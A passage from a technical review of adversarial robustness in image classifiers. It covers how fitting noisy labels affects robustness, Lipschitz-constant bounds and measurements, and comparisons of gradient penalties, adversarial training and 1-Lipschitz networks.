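then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an error of at least 25% under attacks of radius ε. This holds for any data distribution on a bounded region, as long as the label flips are independent and equally likely everywhere.

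A result this general requires an enormous number of examples. Covering all 784-pixel images with l∞ balls of radius 0.1 takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, but Paleka and Sanyal calculate that even a much lower dimension would not explain how strongly label noise affected CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments. Without further assumptions, the required number of examples cannot be much smaller. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they prove that a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and still have an error under attack close to zero, because the training examples are far apart and the regions around the mislabelled ones where it predicts the wrong label take up almost no space.

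The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. One type of classifier makes a tiny exception on the line around each wrong label and remains robust. Another can only make T-shaped exceptions. The stem of each T meets the line at the wrong label, and its wide top extends over the correctly labelled points nearby. Moving many of those points slightly off the line then puts them in the wrong class, even with few training examples. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer have a similar weakness.

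### Random, chosen and human label errors

Paleka and Sanyal prove that an adversary who chooses where to put wrong labels has only a limited advantage over random label flips in making a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They assume that the adversary adds mislabelled examples at points of its choice and that the classifier fits every label. Suppose the adversary can make at least 40% of inputs vulnerable to attacks of radius 0.1, however the classifier fits the labels. Random flips at the same rate then make at least 20% vulnerable at radius 0.2, provided the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. This is because the adversary's wrong labels matter most where there are many data, and random flips eventually reach those places too. The theorem does not cover backdoors or attacks on a single chosen input.

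Human labelling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels chosen by a majority vote of three human annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. Under l∞ attacks, networks trained on the human labels made fewer errors than networks trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

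A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual pictures. In CIFAR-10, the images that annotators mislabelled had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an example when trained without it. An unusual picture has few neighbours, so fitting its wrong label makes few other inputs vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal also prove this for a simple distribution with half the data in a few dense intervals and half in many sparse ones. If all the wrong labels are in the sparse intervals, a classifier can fit them and remain robust on most inputs, but it can't if the same share of labels is wrong everywhere. Experiments that add random label noise may therefore exaggerate the effect of real labelling mistakes on robustness.

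### Accurate but steep regression models

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. Earlier work had shown that this interpolator can fit all the noise in its training labels and still predict almost perfectly on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. This happens when the inputs vary weakly in a very large number of directions. Hao and Zhang prove that under such conditions, if the noise is not too small, the error on ordinary inputs approaches zero as the number of examples grows, while the error under l2 attacks of any fixed radius grows without limit. The correct function is robust, because the true weights have a bounded norm.

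A simplified calculation shows how fitting noisy labels can make a model steep while barely changing its predictions on new inputs. Suppose each input has a weak part, with squared length 1, spread evenly over a million directions. The weak parts of 10,000 training inputs are then almost perpendicular to one another, and the model can fit each label's noise by adding a multiple of that input's weak part to its weights. With noise of variance 0.01, this adds about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to the squared norm of the weights. The weights then have norm 10 or more, so an l2 perturbation of size 0.1 can change the prediction by 1. A new input's weak part is almost perpendicular to those of the training inputs, so the fitted noise typically changes its prediction by only √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01.

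The law of robustness gives a similar result. A linear model has one parameter per input entry, so p equals d and √(nd/p) is √n. For an exact fit, h equals σ², so the bound is of order σ√n, which is also 10 in the example. Adding features does not lower the bound because p and d increase together.

For ridge regression, Hao and Zhang find that, under further conditions, no penalty strength keeps the error under attack bounded while also keeping the ordinary error within a constant factor of the interpolator's. The ordinary error of a more robust model may still approach zero, but more slowly. They also prove that very wide two-layer networks can be accurate yet vulnerable in the same way when training barely changes the weights and the network behaves like a linear function of them.

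The result for the linear model requires label noise. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so its norm is no larger than theirs and it is at least as flat as the true function.

### Why the converse does not follow

Each of these results shows that, under its own conditions, a model that has fitted noise must be steep or vulnerable. Where Sanyal and colleagues' theorem applies, a classifier with low enough error under attack must have failed to fit at least one wrong label. But this does not imply that adversarial training will find such a classifier, or that training for robustness removes the effect of the wrong labels.

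Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. An ordinarily trained network fitted every label, while a network trained against l∞ attacks of radius 0.3 misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But about 9,000 of the 60,000 training examples had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted about 8,000 of them. Only around 900 of the random labels can have been correct by chance.

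Adversarial training can also keep a network from fitting some correct labels. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that training accuracy fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 97.23% with adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.25, and to 86.03% at a radius of 1. Test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and 81.62%. The training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong were more unusual than average, and some closely resembled test images that the networks also got wrong.

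A flat classifier follows the majority of nearby labels, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier case with four neighbouring examples and τ = 1, the 1-Lipschitz score did not fit the single wrong label. If instead the three labels at one point are wrong and the fourth is correct, the same Lipschitz cap makes the classifier predict the wrong class for all four.

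## Measurements of trained networks

Researchers have to measure how steep a trained network is at images outside its training set, because the proofs show only that adversarial training penalises steepness near the training images. Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers measure bounds on it, and these bounds can differ enormously.

### Upper bounds

The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of even a tiny network. For example, a network with one input x can add two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), to output |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because the first matrix maps every change in x to the direction (1, −1), while the second stretches the direction (1, 1) most.

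A convex relaxation gives a tighter bound by using what is known about each unit. When the input of a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some amount a in the same direction and by no more than d, so a(d − a) is never negative. In the example, suppose x changes by d and the outputs of the two units change by a and b. The second unit's input changes by −d, so b(−d − b) is never negative either. Multiplying out confirms that

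d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a + b is at most d. This gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. Both multipliers are 2 here, but in a larger network a computer searches for the best ones by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The resulting bound is usually higher than the exact constant, because the relaxation allows combinations of changes that the real units cannot produce.

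Solving the whole program at once takes too much computation for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) solves a small problem for each layer instead, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. The method can also bound the local constant within a ball around one input. If a hidden unit's input is 2 at the centre of the ball and can move by at most 0.5, its ReLU stays on throughout the ball, with a slope of 1. As the ball shrinks, fewer units can switch, and the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their bounds closely match how robust the networks are.

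### Lower bounds

The Jacobian norm at any input is a lower bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs as their lower bound. In one small network this was 19.4, whereas the largest ratio of output change to input distance between any two training inputs was only 8.8. A line between two distant inputs crosses flat stretches as well as steep ones, which lowers the ratio.

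For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 10⁴⁰ times the lower bound. The upper bound, a product over the layers, was already around 10²⁷ before training.

Several checks suggest that the lower bound describes behaviour near the data better than the upper bound does. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8, the upper bound was 389.1, and the largest slope found at a million points spread over the whole input region was 144.2. For a smaller ImageNet network, Khromov and Singh averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at the averaged images were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high. In six CIFAR-10 networks, evaluating the Jacobian at adversarially perturbed images changed the lower bound by less than 6%.

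A million points can cover a two-dimensional region, but not the space of images with 150,528 numbers each. The checks on image networks would all miss a steep region far from all real images, so they do not determine the global constant. The lower bound also depends on how many images the researchers examine. It was on average 21% lower with 50,000 ImageNet images than with the full training set.

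### Local constants after adversarial training

To compare training methods, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured steepness around test images. For each test image x, they searched the l∞ ball of radius ε for the point x′ with the largest ratio

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

using ten gradient steps, and then averaged these ratios over the test set. The result is an average of local lower bounds, since a better search might find steeper points.

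On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. They trained one large network for each method and setting, and measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack. The table includes two methods that are new here. Local linear regularisation penalises curvature in the loss near an input. Robust self-training adds the loss under attack to the ordinary loss. It normally uses unlabelled images too, but here they used only labelled ones.

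| Training on CIFAR-10 | Measured local constant | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Local linear regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 23.8 | 83.9% | 41.8% |
| Robust self-training, weight 0.5 | 20.7 | 85.1% | 39.6% |
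| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Adversarial training lowered the measured Lipschitz constant to about 1/16 of its value after ordinary training, and the strongest TRADES setting lowered it to about 1/33. The constant was measured on test images, so the reduction extends beyond the training data. Robustness carried over less well, since under attack the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images.

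Other teams' networks show the same broad pattern. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) collected more than 80 published robust networks in *RobustBench* and found that, for a given architecture, ordinary training produces much steeper networks than robust training, both at the output and at intermediate layers. Roth and colleagues measured the singular values of the Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches perturbations in different directions. Adversarial training made them much smaller, while penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices hardly changed them.

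### Similar constants, different robustness

The gradient penalty is the clearest exception in the CIFAR-10 table. Its Lipschitz constant is almost the same as TRADES's at weight 1, but its robust accuracy is half as high. In robust self-training, raising the weight on the loss under attack from 0.5 to 2 increased both the constant and the robust accuracy.

Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between flatness and robustness is 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. Across the seven trained with adversarial training, TRADES or robust self-training, it is only 0.11. The measured constant separates these seven from the other three but barely predicts which of the seven is most robust. Seven is a small sample, and with one run for each setting, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

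On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the mismatch is larger. With ε = 0.005, Yang and colleagues found:

| Training on Restricted ImageNet | Measured local constant | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 887 | 62.1% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 1 | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| Adversarial training | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 201 | 82.1% |

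The network trained with TRADES at weight 1 had a Lipschitz constant more than seven times that of the adversarially trained network, yet its robust accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points lower. Its constant was also more than twice that of the network trained with the gradient penalty, but it was far more robust.

A network can also be too flat. When trained with TRADES at weight 6, the smaller of two MNIST networks had a Lipschitz constant of 2.9, a robust accuracy of 93.7% and an accuracy of 97.5% on ordinary images. With adversarial training, the figures were 8.8, 97.2% and 99.3%.

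Differences in margin may explain many of these exceptions, since the guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. The tables give only the constant, and two networks with equal constants may have very different margins. The network trained with the gradient penalty correctly classified only 94.9% of its training images even without an attack, so many of its margins may be small.

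The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network by 16 would lower its constant from 425.7 to 26.6, close to the value for adversarial training, but leave its robust accuracy at zero. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained against l∞ attacks are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their predicted probabilities imply, and that multiplying their scores by a factor above 1 makes the probabilities more accurate. Some of the measured flattening may therefore come from smaller scores.

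### Network size and training time

The constant also depends on the size of the network. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks, a common type for images, of different widths on CIFAR-10 and recorded the largest Jacobian norm over the training images:

| Number of weights | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 148 |
| About 39,000 | 756 |
| About 153,000 | 172 |

At the largest width in this comparison, the norm had fallen to 106. The norm peaks when the number of weights is close to the number of training images, here 50,000. At about that size a network can only just fit its training data, whereas a larger one can fit the data exactly in many ways, some of them flatter. The decline beyond the peak is consistent with the law of robustness, although that law concerns the global Lipschitz constant, which these measurements do not capture.

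Larger networks can also be flatter after adversarial training. Yang and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST, and the larger one had the lower Lipschitz constant under every training method. With adversarial training, the constant was 6.1 for the larger network and 8.8 for the smaller one. The networks differed in both depth and width, so width alone may not explain the result.

Training time also has a large effect. In one of Khromov and Singh's small networks, the largest Jacobian norm rose from 0.37 before training to about 24 after. The constant also rose with squared error, which does not reward ever larger scores as cross-entropy does, so that reward is probably not the only cause. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for 344,370 steps, and the product of its layers' norms was still rising at the end. In Luo's analysis,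 the random choice of examples for each training step keeps increasing this product even after the average gradient has almost vanished. A network trained for longer may therefore have a larger constant for that reason alone. Luo and colleagues note that few studies have tracked the constant through training.

### Measured constants under label noise

Fitting wrong labels need not make a network much steeper near its training images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in l∞ distance. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, this distance fell to 0.125. For a fixed difference in scores, the minimum slope needed to separate the closest pair therefore rises by a factor of only 1.7. Since 0.125 is still more than twice the usual perturbation radius of 0.031, a classifier could fit every random label and still be flat within that radius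 of every training image. In the SVHN set of house numbers, random labels reduced the smallest distance from 0.094 to 0.012, so no classifier could do this at the same radius.

Two sets of measurements seem to disagree about how label noise affects a trained network's Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh expected the constant to rise with label noise for as long as the network can memorise the wrong labels, and then to fall. They reasoned that a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by giving the same output for every input, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Their experiments showed this rise and fall, with the turning point at a higher noise level in larger networks. Very large networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. Luo instead found that the constant fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to one.

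| | Khromov and Singh | Luo |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
| Networks | Convolutional, 15 widths | Fully connected, one size |
| Measure | Largest Jacobian norm at training images | Product of layers' spectral norms |
| Length of training | Until almost no further change, or 20,000 passes through the data | Not stated |
| Effect of more label noise | Rise, then fall | Steady fall |

Luo's theory assumes that wrong labels contribute nothing to the average gradient, so a share η of wrong labels leaves only a share 1 − η of the usual push on the weights. If training on clean labels multiplies the upper bound by 100, then with half the labels wrong it multiplies it by about 100^0.5, or 10. (This leaves out a smaller term for the randomness of the training steps.)

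The assumption is plausible early in training, when the wrong labels of similar images push the weights in different directions and largely cancel. It fails later if the network starts to memorise, because an image with a fixed wrong label keeps pushing the weights until the network fits that label. More label noise could therefore lower the Lipschitz constant early in training and raise it once the network has fitted the noise, so both results could be correct for different stages.

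A lack of capacity is a less likely explanation for Luo's result. The MNIST network has about 536,000 weights, or nine for every training image, so with enough training it could probably memorise many wrong labels. The difference between the measures may be a better explanation. In a very wide network, Khromov and Singh saw the largest Jacobian norm grow 40-fold during training while the product of the layers' norms grew only 10-fold, so the two may respond differently to label noise. Researchers could settle the question by training one network at each noise level until it has fitted all its labels, and recording both measures throughout. Both experiments used ordinary training, so they do not show how steep an adversarially trained network becomes when it fits wrong labels.

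### Correlation and cause

A Lipschitz constant that is low enough relative to the margin guarantees robustness, so a causal link exists. But comparisons between training methods cannot show how much of the gain in robustness comes from flattening, because switching from ordinary to adversarial training also changes the margins, the scale of the scores and the accuracy. TRADES also has an advantage in these measurements, because its penalty and Yang and colleagues' measure both compare a network's output at an image with its output at the worst nearby point that a search can find.

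Yang and colleagues measured both the Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy with ten-step gradient searches. If a network's gradients are misleading, both searches may fail, which would make the network look flatter and more robust than it is. Under a stronger attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.1% to 14.6% for local linear regularisation, but only from 43.5% to 42.1% for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues did not remeasure the constant with a stronger search.

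Comparisons within a single method are more informative, because the training objective stays the same. Yang and colleagues retrained some of their networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For adversarial training, robust self-training and two settings of TRADES, they did this on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In all eight cases, the constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions:

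| Method and data | Constant without and with dropout | Robust accuracy without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (weight 6), CIFAR-10 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 48.6% → 52.3% |
| Adversarial training, SVHN | 16.5 → 11.7 | 54.2% → 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 26.2 → 31.6 | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| Robust self-training (weight 2), CIFAR-10 | 23.8 → 34.5 | 41.8% → 40.2% |

This is better evidence for a link than the comparison across methods, but the sizes of the changes do not match well. In the last row, the constant rose by 45% while robust accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Dropout also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, which could by itself make a network both flatter and more robust on new images.

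## Experiments that compare the two methods on perturbed inputs

Researchers can compare the two methods by training similar networks with each and attacking both. If adversarial training were only a form of Lipschitz regularisation, a direct Lipschitz penalty should make a network equally hard to attack. The results depend heavily on the kind of Lipschitz regularisation used. Under small l∞ attacks on ImageNet, a gradient penalty gives accuracy within five percentage points of adversarial training. 1-Lipschitz networks provide proofs of robustness that adversarial training cannot, but they classify fewer images correctly.

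### Gradient penalties in place of adversarial training

To first order, adversarial training with radius ε is ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of strength ε. The penalty can even be computed with a miniature attack. Finlay and colleagues take a step of length h = 0.001 in the direction d that raises the loss fastest, and use the approximation

‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≈ (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h.

If h equalled ε, the ordinary loss plus ε times this estimate would be ℓ(x + εd), the loss in one-step adversarial training. The two methods therefore differ only in how far from the image they evaluate the loss.

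Early experiments used very small perturbations. In 2018, Finlay and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 networks with l2 perturbations of size 0.1. The error rate was 74% after ordinary training and 54% after one-step l2 adversarial training. It fell to 43% when they also penalised the largest gradient in each batch and passed the scores through a tanh layer, which squashes large values. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding error rates were 54%, 13.5% and 12.1%.

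The tanh layer makes the effect of the penalty hard to isolate. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation needed to cause an error was 0.30 with one-step adversarial training and 0.56 with both the penalty and the tanh layer. In the related experiment described earlier, a penalty on the largest gradient without a tanh layer raised the median only to 0.31. A tanh layer can also flatten the gradients that an attack follows while leaving the decision boundary unchanged, so part of the gain may come from weakening the attack.

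A much stronger result came from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer, an image network with attention layers, on the full ImageNet data with 1,000 classes. Their objective was

0.8 · loss + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

Relative to the loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the first-order formula gives. The researchers compared the resulting network with one trained by three-step adversarial training at the same radius. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, some of which do not use the network's gradients.

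| Training on ImageNet | No attack | l∞ 1/255 | l∞ 2/255 | l∞ 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The accuracy gap between adversarial training and the penalty grows with the perturbation radius, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, as expected from the first-order argument. The gaps at small radii may slightly understate the advantage of adversarial training, which might have done better there if the training radius had been smaller. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but cut accuracy on unperturbed images to about 76%. Under a 100-step attack, the gap stayed below ten points at every radius up to 32/255.

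### Why earlier gradient penalties did worse

Yang and colleagues' gradient penalty reached only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their perturbation radius was twice as large, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point to the activation function as a more general reason for such results. They replaced the ReLU activations in a ResNet-50 network with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU, and trained each version with both methods. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then under AutoAttack at 4/255.

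| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9%, 6.8% | 59.5%, 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3%, 30.0% | 59.3%, 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8%, 30.6% | 60.6%, 33.4% |

A network trained with the gradient penalty scores within three points of an adversarially trained one if its activation is smooth, but performs very poorly if it uses ReLU. The choice of activation has little effect on adversarial training.

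A single unit, ReLU(wx + b), illustrates the difficulty. Its slope is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A small change to b usually leaves the slope unchanged, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero. A slightly larger change may switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, but gradient descent can't take this jump into account because it uses only the derivative. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually with b, so training can reduce it step by step.

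Besides smoothness, training required an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a low enough learning rate at the start, when the gradient norm changes drastically. Training failed without these, which suggests that the results of some older comparisons depended on how well the researchers minimised the gradient penalty, as well as on how much robustness a small gradient brings.

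The two methods can find different functions even when their robust accuracy is similar. On images that the networks misclassified without an attack, the adversarially trained Swin transformer mostly had large loss gradients, while the one trained with the gradient penalty had small gradients on many. This difference is consistent with the first-order formula, which relates the two objectives only for a fixed network.

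In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the direction of the gradient, not its overall size. For each image, they trained the network to make the gradient of a likely class's score large at the edges of objects and small elsewhere. The network classified 35.0% of images correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 51.6% with the penalty on size. The network may have become less steep as a side effect, so the result does not separate the effect of direction from that of steepness. It does show that a network can become partly robust without an explicit limit on steepness.

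### How one-step adversarial training fails

One-step adversarial training needs four passes through the network per batch, compared with five for the gradient penalty and eight for three-step adversarial training. However, a network trained with the one-step method can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while its training loss stays low. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

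It happens when the loss bends within the perturbation radius. Let t be the distance from an image along the direction of the attack, as a fraction of ε, and suppose the loss is

0.1 + 12t(1 − t).

The loss is 0.1 at the original image (t = 0) and rises steeply from there. The one-step attack follows this slope all the way to t = 1, where the loss is again 0.1, so the loss measured under attack during training is low. The loss peaks at 3.1 halfway along, at t = 0.5. An attack with several smaller steps would stop at that peak, and the network would probably misclassify the image.

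Training can even encourage this shape, because it minimises the loss at distance ε, and the loss can be low there even if it rises at smaller distances, provided it falls back by ε. The network then resists the one-step attack but not smaller perturbations in the same direction.

A gradient penalty avoids this weakness. In the example, the loss rises at a rate of 12 per radius at the image, so the first-order formula adds a penalty of 12 where one-step adversarial training adds nothing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that one-step adversarial training fails unless the attack starts from a randomly perturbed image, whereas their gradient penalty does not need a random start. However, as described earlier, a gradient penalty misses a loss that is flat at the image and rises only some distance away.

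In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed another remedy, which keeps the loss close to linear by penalising the angle between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero, however steep the loss is. In the example above, the gradient points the opposite way for every t above 0.5, which gives the largest possible penalty.

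The linearity penalty keeps the loss nearly linear, so that one step again finds the worst perturbation and adversarial training can reduce the loss there. It does not directly limit how steep the loss is. When the loss is nearly linear, one-step adversarial training is almost the same as a gradient penalty. This failure therefore occurs where the first-order approximation that links the two methods is inaccurate.

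A penalty on curvature can still leave a network vulnerable if the loss curves at points where its curvature was not measured during training. This may be why Yang and colleagues' network with local linear regularisation did much worse under a stronger attack.

### Penalising changes in random directions

A cheaper kind of Lipschitz regularisation uses no attack and no gradient with respect to the input. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y. They then penalise the network φ, which converts images into short lists of features, by

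max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).

This is zero if the features change by no more than L times the change in the image. A separate classifier assigns the image to the class with the nearest prototype, an example image that training adjusts. If the classifier tolerates any feature change up to r and the feature map φ has local Lipschitz constant L, the whole system tolerates any image change up to r/L.

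The penalty clearly helped on MNIST. Under a 40-step l∞ attack of radius 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while every network without it fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy on unperturbed digits was 98.1%, slightly higher than without the penalty. Khan and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, networks adversarially trained on digits kept about 90% accuracy at the larger radius of 0.3, so the penalty probably protects much less than adversarial training, even on MNIST.

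On colour photographs, the penalty increased the average l2 perturbation needed to change a prediction only slightly or not at all. For the prototype classifier on CIFAR-10, this perturbation was 0.194 with and without the penalty, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. The results were somewhat better under l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, where the penalised prototype classifier was the most robust of the six classifiers that Khan and colleagues compared.

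Sampling random neighbours is a poor way to find steep directions in a high-dimensional space. Take a function of 3,072 pixel values that has slope 10 in one direction and is flat in all others. A random step of length 1 moves only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, along the steep direction, so the output changes by about 0.18. The penalty is therefore based on a slope of 0.18, while an adversary can exploit the slope of 10. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the problem is about half as severe there.

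Training often failed to enforce the limit L, even for random neighbours. With L = 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit at the end of training. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the share on CIFAR-10 to 40% but lowered accuracy to 67%. On Imagenette, the stronger penalty cut accuracy from 66% to 31% in the networks with a linear classifier. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the radius r/L is therefore not a certificate for these networks.

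### Adding a layer penalty to adversarial training

Instead of replacing adversarial training, a Lipschitz penalty can supplement it. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, minimise

adversarial training loss + λ₁ · (total size of the weights) + λ₂ · (sum of the logarithms of the layers' Lipschitz bounds).

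The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the last term penalises the usual upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant, except that it leaves out the final layer.

The method needs a fast bound for convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. A convolution amplifies each spatial frequency by its own factor. The one-dimensional kernel (1, −1), for example, replaces each pixel with its difference from the next, so it turns a constant row into zeros but doubles the magnitude of each pixel in a row that alternates between 1 and −1. For a single channel, the largest factor over all frequencies is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, and it is almost exact for large images. Araujo and colleagues check a grid of frequencies and combine the results across channels.

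Estimating the spectral norm on a grid of frequencies took about half a millisecond per layer in tests, compared with four to five milliseconds for ten rounds of power iteration. The estimates averaged 98% to 99% of the true norm. A slight underestimate is good enough for a penalty, but a certificate would need a correction for the frequencies between the grid points.

In one experiment, large CIFAR networks were trained against ten-step l∞ attacks of radius 8/255, then tested with 200-step attacks at the same radius and with l2 attacks of radius 0.8. The l2 ball of that radius has about the same volume as the l∞ ball used in training.

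| Data and training | No attack | l∞ 8/255 | l2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.4% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with layer penalty | 80.8% | 45.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 59.1% | 19.9% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with layer penalty | 55.2% | 21.5% | 22.6% |

The largest gains are in the l2 norm, which the spectral norms directly concern and adversarial training did not cover. This suggests that the penalty adds protection that adversarial training in one norm does not provide. The l∞ gains are smaller and come with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under l∞ attack by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 5.6 points. TRADES can make a similar trade-off by adjusting its penalty weight, so a gain of this kind is not enough evidence that the layer penalty is needed.

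On ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 51.9% on unperturbed images, from 11.8% to 12.3% under l∞ attacks of radius 8/255, and from 30.7% to 33.8% under l2 attacks of radius 1. Araujo and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, and the half-point gain under l∞ attacks could easily be due to chance.

The penalty also reduced the norm of the whole network's Jacobian near the test images. Roth and colleagues had found that penalising the layers' spectral norms hardly changed the Jacobian. The results may differ because Araujo and colleagues include batch normalisation in their penalty, so the batch normalisation layers cannot undo the restriction on the others.

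Adversarial training has since improved by much more than these gains. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested public ImageNet networks at l∞ radius 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 35.0% accuracy, while the largest size of Swin transformer, also adversarially trained, kept 59.6%. That improvement of almost 25 points came from better architectures and training recipes, without a layer penalty. A gain of one to three points over an older baseline may disappear when the newer recipes are used.

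### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that its output can't change by more than its input does, whereas a penalty only discourages larger changes during training. The network usually does this with orthogonal weight matrices. These preserve distances exactly, so multiplying their Lipschitz constants gives the exact constant for their product, without the overestimate that usually accumulates across layers.

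Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, and an ordinary gradient step would not. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update each matrix by multiplying it with another orthogonal matrix,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix and A is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign. In two dimensions, A has zeros on the diagonal and the entries −a and a elsewhere, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a.

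Computing the whole series at every step would be slow, and training steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually stop after three to five terms. For a = 0.03, stopping after A²/2 lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

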